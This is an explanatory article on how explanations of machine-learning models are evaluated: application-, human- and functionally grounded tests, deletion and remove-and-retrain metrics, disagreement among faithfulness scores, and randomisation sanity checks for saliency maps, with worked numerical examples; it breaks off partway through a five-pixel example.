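# Application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally grounded evaluation of AI explanations

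## The three kinds of evaluation

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that aims to make trained models understandable to people. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by reading those weights. An explanation method produces a human-readable account of why a model gave an output, or of how the model works. Researchers have published hundreds of these methods, some of which contradict one another, so the field needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted the possible tests into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with experts doing their real work, human-grounded evaluation tests it with people doing a simplified task, and functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal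 score that requires no human participants. Surveys of the field still use their terms.

### Some vocabulary

Many of the best-known methods are feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a patient's record) for its influence on the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heat map over its pixels. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the original model's output for each copy and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the attribution scores. Anchors, a later method, gives a rule instead of scores. The rule is a few conditions on the input, and as long as they hold, the model's output almost always stays the same. A prototype explanation shows the input beside representative examples, or parts of examples, that the model treats as similar. Mechanistic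 interpretability research tries to explain a neural network by its internal parts and their causal roles.

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them because people can't judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation. For example, a saliency map for a chest X-ray might highlight a corner where there is no lung. Someone looking at the map can't tell whether it is faithful and the classifier is bad because it relies on that corner, or whether the classifier is fine and the map is wrong.

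### Why anyone needs an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two common approaches to evaluating interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it was interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules or linear models with few non-zero weights, and then wrote algorithms to find the best model within that class. Both approaches relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability.

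Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in judging interpretability by intuition, since people are the right judges of what people understand, and the standard examples did look reasonable. But intuition gave no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, or to decide whether all models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable. It also could not show whether different applications need different explanations. Their definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, deliberately leaves most of these questions open, and they wanted experiments to answer them.

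Doshi-Velez and Kim begin with why people want explanations, and the rest of their account depends on this. Many machines, such as those that sort letters by postal code or choose advertisements, give no reasons for their decisions, because mistakes do little harm or because people trust the system after long testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they care about.

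Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can measure the error and include it in their calculations. They can't do this with incompleteness, because the thing that might go wrong is missing from the formal problem. A lender may want a fair classifier but be unable to specify every form of unfairness. The engineers of a complex system cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Scientists want knowledge, which nobody knows how to specify in advance. In some problems, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, compete, and people have to settle the trade-off case by case. In each of these cases, an explanation gives people a chance to notice what the formal objective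 left out.

On this view, an explanation is a check on something else, so its quality depends on what it is meant to detect. This favours evaluating explanations on concrete tasks. The argument also implies that explanations are less necessary where researchers have formalised a criterion, as they have for some notions of fairness and privacy, because they can test for it directly.

### What each kind of test involves

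*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation by how well its intended users do the real task with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list two kinds of experiment. Domain experts do either the exact task or a shorter or partial version, which saves time and makes more experts willing to take part. Both kinds measure what the application is meant to achieve, such as finding errors, discovering new facts or reducing discrimination. For a system that gives homework hints, the measure is the student's score on a later test. These experiments are slow, expensive and hard to design well, but they measure the outcome that matters, so a good result is strong evidence that the explanation works.

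They also require a baseline here, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. Without it, a result is hard to interpret. If a saliency map improves doctors' diagnoses a little, a sentence from a colleague might have improved them far more. If the map does nothing, the map may be at fault, or it may be a task where no explanation would help. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) repeat the requirement in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, their survey of explanation methods for language models, and remark that researchers in that area rarely run application-grounded evaluations.

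*Human-grounded evaluation* keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants can usually do it, so experimenters can recruit more of them for less money. It suits general questions about explanations, for instance which kind people grasp best when they have only seconds to look, because the experimenter can hold everything else fixed. The 2017 proposal gives three designs:

- In a binary forced choice, participants see pairs of explanations and pick the better one.
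- In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give some other, desired output. The name now also covers a version in which the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts how the output changes.

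Forward simulation resembles an earlier test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes. In the intrusion test that Jonathan Chang and colleagues published in 2009, participants had to tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. Someone who can spot the corruption has understood something about what the model produces. Simulation tests like this measure simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Forced choice measures preference, which is a much weaker standard because people can prefer an explanation that misleads them.

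*Functionally grounded evaluation* uses no people. It scores an explanation by a formal measure, which serves as a proxy for the outcome that matters. This requires no recruits or ethics board approval, and a computer can score thousands of variants of a method. Doshi-Velez and Kim list two experiments of this kind. A researcher may show better predictive accuracy for a type of model that people have already found interpretable, or may show that a new method does better on some formal property, such as using fewer features. Both depend on earlier human experiments showing that the model type is interpretable or that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow formal scores when a method is too immature for human testing or when such testing would be unethical.

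Neither of those experiments measures faithfulness. Much of the later work with formal scores does, and the meaning of "functionally grounded" has shifted with it. Madsen and colleagues describe functionally grounded evaluation as checking that an explanation accurately reflects the model, and human-grounded evaluation as checking that it is useful to people. This shift complicates the rule that researchers should first validate a proxy with people, because participants in a user study cannot see what the model computes. Some critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match users' expectations over methods that reflect the network more closely.

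*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report from a specialist seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, therefore recommends the opposite order, with technical checks of fidelity and stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) before any user study. The two orders guard against different mistakes. Technical checks can rule out a map that misdescribes the classifier, however much doctors might like it, before anyone recruits doctors for a study. But a map that passes these checks may still be useless in practice, and only testing it with people can show whether it is.

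### One saliency map, three tests

For example, a classifier might estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and another method might draw a saliency map for each image.

A tester can compute a functionally grounded score without involving a doctor or patient. The tester ranks the pixels of an X-ray by their heat on the map, blanks them out from the hottest downwards, and records the classifier's probability after each step. If the hottest pixels are the ones that matter to the classifier, the probability should drop quickly, and faster than when the tester blanks pixels in random order. The method's score is the area under the falling curve, averaged over thousands of X-rays.

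A human-grounded version might recruit two hundred people with no medical training. All of them study a set of X-rays along with the classifier's outputs, and half also see the saliency maps. Everyone then predicts the classifier's outputs for new images. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong, so participants don't need medical knowledge. If the group with maps predicts better, they have learned something about the classifier from the maps.

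In the application-grounded test, radiologists diagnose patients. One group gets the classifier's prediction alone, another gets the prediction and the map, and a third gets the prediction and a short note by a human colleague, which serves as the human-produced baseline. The experimenters count correct diagnoses. They should also count separately the cases where the classifier is wrong, because one purpose of an explanation is to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

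These tests can give conflicting results even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, the hospital with the sickest patients might put a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and the classifier's output might depend mostly on that marker. A faithful map would then highlight the corner. Blanking the corner would make the probability fall sharply, so the deletion score would be excellent. The lay participants would soon learn that a marker means "pneumonia", and their predictions would be excellent too. But the map would give the radiologists no information about the patient's lungs. At best, it would lead them to disregard the classifier, and neither the deletion test nor the test with lay participants measures whether it does.

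*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of explanation research, gives a less contrived example. A saliency map on a mammogram may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, but contribute nothing to the diagnosis or to the choice of what to do next.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in their 2017 paper that the evaluation should match the claim. If researchers claim to help with a particular application, they should test in that application, or at least with people on a closely related task. If they claim only a better algorithm for optimising an agreed formal property, then formal measures are the right evidence, and a study with radiologists would waste the radiologists' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. In the pneumonia example, the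 deletion score can support the claim that this map orders pixels by their effect on the output better than chance does, but not the claim that it helps radiologists.

The rule would be easier to follow if researchers knew which cheap tests can stand in for which expensive ones. Three of the paper's open questions concern this: which proxies suit which real applications, what a simplified task must preserve from the real one, and what researchers should consider when they characterise proxies for the quality of an explanation.

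To answer them, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table $M$ with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. The entry $M_{ij}$ is how well people do task $i$ with method $j$. Their sample entry, as it happens, also concerns pneumonia: how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. With enough entries, an algorithm could look for a short list of numbers $u_i$ to describe each task and another, $v_j$, to describe each method, such that

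$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j .$$

Online shops use the same technique to predict what a customer will like from other customers' ratings. Here it would predict which methods are worth trying on a new task. The hidden numbers might also correspond to meaningful factors, and the paper suggests several. Tasks may differ in whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model, where and how badly the problem statement is incomplete, how much time is available, and how expert the user is. Methods may differ in the basic units of their explanations (raw features, meaningful concepts, prototypes), the number of units, and how those units are organised and combined. Human-grounded experiments could vary these factors one at a time, at much lower cost than filling the table.

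Each entry, however, needs an experiment in a real application, and the entries are only useful if the experiments are comparable, which few have been. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 user studies and found that the experimenters had measured 30 different things. Only 19 studies used an evaluation framework that another study in the sample also used. The review excluded studies of image heat maps and studies with no comparison condition, so it doesn't cover experiments like the pneumonia one. The studies it included all had a comparison condition, which makes them better designed in at least that respect.

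### How often researchers use each kind

The most careful count is still by Nauta and colleagues, who read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence (a handful of examples that look right), 58% applied a quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a user study. Of the papers with a user study, 23% tested with domain experts in a real application. Application-grounded evaluation therefore appeared in about 5% of all the papers (0.22 × 0.23), or roughly sixteen. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) mistakenly gives 23% as the share of all research, which makes expert studies look more than four times as common as they were.

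Over those years, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. Part of the increase in measurement came from papers that measured plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe about the subject. Among papers with quantitative results, 73 measured only one property, often plausibility.

In the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. The text gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but the table of results includes ICLR 2025. Researchers claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of the papers and to run a user study in 11%. Nobody checked these claims for quality, and the evidence for the language model's accuracy is a hand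 check of only 25 answers, which found 88% agreement.

On this evidence, the difference between 11% and the earlier 22% probably doesn't mean that user studies have become rarer. The older sample covered more conferences, including ones on computer vision and language. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to a 2025 conference in each of those fields, they got 19% for CVPR (vision) and 20% for ACL (language). They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

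Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in the Scopus database, only 128, or 0.7%, included a study with people. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", so they counted any paper that describes its user study only in the main text as having none. The true share is surely higher, and they concede that their search could be off by a factor of ten, which would bring it to 7%.

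Of the 253 papers they read closely, 16 were off topic. The other 237 all used such a phrase, but 109 of them had no human evaluation. Of the 128 that did, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and many used students as stand-ins for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Some only asked participants whether they found the system explainable, yes or no. The 2024 overview also found that studies commonly used stand-in users from online panels. It classed only 7% of its sample as driven by a particular domain, though the sample was chosen by judgement and the percentage is rough.

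There are, by contrast, many formal measures. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky et al. reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and grouped the metrics into 41 families. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith reported a preliminary count of nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many of which overlap or have several names. Another speaker, Nava Tintarev, noted that few studies have been replicated.

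People who use explanation methods seem to get little help from this abundance. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 35% had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study. *Position* proposes treating each formal score as a hypothesis about one task and testing whether the score predicts how well people do that task. This is close to the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim put in brackets nine years earlier.

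Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19% of the 617 papers, and its share rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, reaching 30% at ICLR 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, and they exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The exemption is fair under the 2017 rule as long as the researchers promise nothing else. Across the whole sample, however, researchers in 76% of the papers claimed to have shown a concrete practical effect, such as finding a model's errors or improving its performance.

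## Scores computed without people

Each of the 362 publications that Dembinsky et al. reviewed introduced a functionally grounded metric or a new variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups of very uneven size. The metric compares an explanation with a known correct answer in 119 publications, alters the input in the order the explanation gives in 75, and measures the explanation's size in 51. Half of the groups have five publications or fewer, and eight have only one. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a score of 0.43 usually means nothing on its own. Researchers can only use it to rank one method against another, or against a random explanation.

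### Size, stability and known answers

The simplest scores measure how much there is to read, such as the number of conditions in a rule or of features with a non-zero score. For saliency maps, a sparsity score measures how strongly the highlighting is concentrated on a few pixels. It doesn't measure faithfulness, since a map that highlights one pixel chosen at random is as sparse as a map can be. It can also be a poor measure of simplicity. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found that three such scores rated the maps of Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights whole regions, as unusually complex. These maps look simpler than most to a person, but the scores treat every pixel as a separate item, so one smooth patch of 5,000 pixels counts as 5,000 items.

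Stability scores compare the explanations of similar inputs. Max-sensitivity, for example, is the largest change in the explanation that a tester can find by altering the input slightly. A low value does not guarantee a good explanation, because a method that draws the same map for every image would get a perfect score. If the model itself reacts sharply to a small change in the input, a faithful explanation should change too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a stability result holds only for the method that produced it, and that researchers too often generalise from one method to explanations as a whole.

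The third family needs a case where the researcher knows the right answer. The researcher can write a model by hand, so that its weights can be read directly, or train a model on artificial data generated by a known rule, though the model may then learn a different rule that fits the data equally well. These cases also tend to be very simple. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried generated images with known answers, but the results did not predict what happened with more complex models.

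Some researchers use human annotations as the known answer, such as an outline someone drew around the bird in a photograph. Dembinsky et al. warn that this tends to measure how plausible an explanation looks to people. If a classifier recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful saliency map will highlight the sky and get a low score.

### The deletion test

A deletion test needs no known answer, only the model. Take a model with three inputs,

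$$f = 3a + 2b + c,$$

and explain its output at $a = b = c = 1$, which is 6. Suppose that one explanation ranks the inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and another ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. The tester sets the inputs to zero one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and writes down the output each time.

| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
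| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| $c$, $b$, $a$ | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The last column gives the area under the curve of outputs, calculated with the trapezoid rule, which adds up the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. The area is 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7 for the first row and 5.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 11 for the second. A lower area means a better ranking, because the output falls fastest when the inputs that matter most are removed first.

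*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which takes the deletion and insertion tests from the paper on an earlier method called RISE, describes the insertion test as adding pixels to an empty image and recording the rise in the model's output, so a higher area is better. In the example, inserting $a$, $b$, $c$ in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6 and an area of 11, while the reverse order gives an area of 7. Each area is 18 minus the deletion area for the same order, so the insertion test adds no information here, but only because the model is a plain sum. With real networks, the direction matters. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some methods score well when testers remove the most relevant pixels first and badly when they remove the least relevant first, or the reverse.

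An area of 7 is evidence that the explanation ranked the inputs by their effect on the output of $f$. The area would be the same even if $f$ made inaccurate predictions or nobody who needed the explanation could read it.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Setting $a$ to zero is harmless in the example because the formula works for any number, but a photograph has no equivalent of zero. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that nobody can delete a pixel, only replace its value, and that replacing it with black tests something different from replacing it with white. Replacing pixels with any colour soon produces a picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may then fall because the picture is strange, rather than because the replaced pixels were important. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable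 AI* that these two causes are hard to separate.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy can fall because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on images with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53%. So the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information a classifier needs, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

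Choosing the replacement carefully partly addresses this problem. In *DocXEval*, a study of models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of replacements for words, positions and image patches. They inserted each combination at random places and measured how well the model still performed. This can identify a less disruptive replacement, but the altered documents are still abnormal.

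### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' own answer was a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

1. The tester trains a classifier and uses the explanation method to draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, the tester replaces the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. The tester trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues did this five times and averaged the results.
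4. The tester repeats the procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The new network is trained on images that contain average-coloured patches, so the patches are no longer unfamiliar input. If its accuracy still falls, the replaced pixels presumably held information that was not available elsewhere in the image. A better explanation method should make accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced.

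They compared every method with a random ranking of the pixels and with a Sobel filter, a simple formula for finding edges in a picture. Neither control uses the model. The three basic methods were the gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (a gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network). On all three image collections and at every level of deletion, these methods did worse than the random ranking and no better than the edge filter. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work.

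People often prefer maps averaged over several noisy copies of an image, because they look cleaner. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, also failed to beat random deletion, although it averages fifteen maps for each image. But two variants did far better than everything else: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gain, but noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

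### What retraining measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) is more sceptical, and treats a ROAR result as a sign of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

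An artificial example in Hooker and colleagues' paper supports the sceptical reading, although they present it as a success. The data had 16 inputs, and only four carried information about the label. They deleted the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative inputs began to go. But all 16 inputs contained the same random noise in different amounts, so a model could use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel the noise in the other four. They fitted a least-squares model, which can reduce its error this way. Its accuracy probably fell because it had been relying on those 12 inputs, in which case the test without retraining correctly showed that they mattered to the model. ROAR correctly identified the inputs that carry information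 about the label, but the original model was probably using the others as well.

Redundant information causes a related problem. Suppose an X-ray identifies the hospital twice, with a metal marker and a printed code, and the original classifier uses only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker, and the tester deletes the marker. The new network learns to read the code, so its accuracy hardly changes and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues expected accuracy in such cases to drop suddenly once every copy of the information had been removed.

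The most damaging criticism concerns the shape of the deleted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) first deleted parts of bird photographs at random, without using the model to choose them. When they deleted a random half of the pixels, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy, but when they deleted a single rectangle of the same area, it reached 28%. Scattered holes are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than one large hole.

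They then blurred the saliency maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, and it may destroy some. Yet one kind of blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, though some of the differences were small. Results were similar on ROAD, a later variant designed to stop the retrained network from using the shape of the deleted area to predict the class. Across the unblurred methods, the smoothness of the maps alone predicted most of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

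This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since methods that delete whole objects leave large holes. Klein and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad and VarGrad to other methods, using a range of other metrics, and found no substantial gain in faithfulness. Shape may also partly explain why the basic methods failed, but their scattered maps did not beat random pixels, which are also scattered.

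ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Tomsett and colleagues note that it scores a method over a whole dataset and cannot score an individual map. A radiologist with one X-ray and one map would therefore learn little from it.

### Whether the metrics agree

The many available metrics may not rank explanation methods in even roughly the same order. Tomsett and colleagues tested several deletion scores on a small image classifier and concluded that the scores did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Their results also depended on details such as whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random ones.

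Klein and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 17 methods and 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. They tested whether metrics for the same property, such as faithfulness, agreed on each method's rank more than random rankings would. On the image data, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, which did best overall. For four others, including Occlusion (which covers parts of the input one at a time and records how far the output falls), the metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases. At the study's threshold, chance alone would produce agreement in about 10%. Disagreement was similar across networks and datasets.

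The newer results from *DocXEval* are more encouraging. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 methods on 17 metrics and found strong correlations among several of the faithfulness scores. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method. However, many of the correlated scores are computed by replacing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, which is also how Occlusion works. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises the general objection that a perturbation test closely resembling an explanation method may mostly measure that resemblance.

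Metrics can also disagree without either being wrong, because they test different claims. Infidelity uses the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. The tester perturbs the input, predicts the change in output from the scores, and averages the squared error of the prediction. In the three-input example, suppose one explanation gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the scores 30, 20 and 10, and another gives them 2, 3 and 1. The first has the right order, so its deletion area is 7, against 8 for the second. But its scores are ten times too large. If the tester sets one input at a time to zero, the first explanation's infidelity is 378, against 0.67 for the second. Lower is better on both metrics.

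Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between infidelity and two common scores for text, and between the two text scores themselves. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when the model receives only the words the explanation selected, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed. For example, a classifier might call a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent". If a review contains both, an explanation that selects only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that word is enough for a positive result. Its comprehensiveness is zero, the same as for an explanation that selects only "the", because "excellent" is still in the review.

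Klein and colleagues propose handling disagreement between metrics by using many of them and reporting the spread of a method's ranks alongside the average, which guards against researchers picking the one flattering score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that users first have to decide what the explanation is supposed to claim. They use the example of American lenders, who must by law give the principal reasons for refusing someone a loan. This legal setting justifies some of the choices in a faithfulness test but leaves others open. If lenders and regulators settled the rest, a good score would show that the stated reasons match the model's behaviour, but not whether applicants can use those reasons to spot an error in their records or improve their next application.

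## Do saliency maps depend on the model's weights?

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers makes its predictions worthless, so a saliency map that explains those predictions should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this and found that some popular methods drew almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. One of the researchers, Kim, had proposed the three kinds of evaluation with Doshi-Velez a year earlier. The randomisation tests are functionally grounded because a computer can compare the maps. They also delete no pixels, so they avoid the unnatural images that make deletion scores hard to interpret.

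### How the methods compute a map

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class when it receives the image $x$. The gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives each pixel a number for how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Gradient times input multiplies this number by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

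Both methods miss effects that have levelled off. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and then stays flat. At brightness 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give the pixel a score of 0, although it raised the network's score by 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients, written $\nabla S$, along a straight path from a baseline $x_0$ (usually a black image) to $x$:

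$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x_0) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(x_0 + t\,(x - x_0)\big)\, dt .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the brightness of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, the pixel scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

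For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so Integrated Gradients equals $(x - x_0) \odot w$. Adebayo and colleagues give half of this, $(x - x_0) \odot w/2$, because they put an extra factor of $t$ inside the integral. The model $3a + 2b + c$ shows the error. With a baseline of zero, the correct scores at $a = b = c = 1$ are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to the output of 6, while the halved scores add up to 3. The error doesn't affect their experiments, because halving every score changes neither the ranks nor the signs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that Occlusion gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients on a linear model, so the two methods can differ only on nonlinear models.

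Guided Backprop changes how the gradient travels back through the network's rectifiers, which are units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $f$ is the value a rectifier passed forward and $R$ is the signal that reaches it from the layer above, Guided Backprop passes back

$$\mathbf{1}[f > 0]\; \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\; R ,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary gradient has only the first bracket. When a signal of −2 reaches an active rectifier, the gradient passes back −2 and Guided Backprop passes back 0. The resulting maps look much cleaner than gradient maps.

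Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells, adds the grids together and drops negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

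Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the Guided Backprop map to add fine detail.

### The 2018 tests

Adebayo and colleagues ran three versions of the test.

- In *cascading randomisation*, they gave the top layer (the one nearest the output) new random weights and drew the maps again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left.
- In *independent randomisation*, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to find out which layers a map depends on.
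- In the *label test*, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it classified more than 95% of its training images "correctly". The labels no longer had anything to do with the images, so the network could only memorise them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

In medical imaging, the label test would mean assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and training a network on them. If this network produces the same saliency maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps do not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

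The largest model in the main experiments was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose weights were randomised in 17 stages. The experiments also used a small convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The new weights came from a narrow bell curve around zero, and using a uniform distribution instead gave the same results.

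They measured similarity in four ways. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. They computed it on the raw scores and again on their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. For ImageNet they added two measures designed for natural images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps, and HOG correlates the directions of their edges. As a control, they compared gradient-based maps of 50 images with pure noise, and every measure came within 0.005 of zero, so a similarity well above zero needs an explanation.

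Gradient maps passed both the weight tests and the label test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that hardly changed on any architecture or dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backprop maps from the trained network and a completely random copy were virtually indistinguishable. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, its Guided Backprop maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

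"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also classed Grad-CAM as passing, though the evidence is less clear. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed close to that of the two methods that failed, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, so the classification was presumably based on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

### The right outline with the wrong signs

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After several stages of weight randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when calculated from absolute values. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

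A row of five pixels can show how this happens. Three of the pixels are black, like most pixels in a picture of a digit, and two networks each have random gradients at this input.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient, first network | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gradient, second network | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
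| Product, first network | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Product, second network | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | 2.7 |

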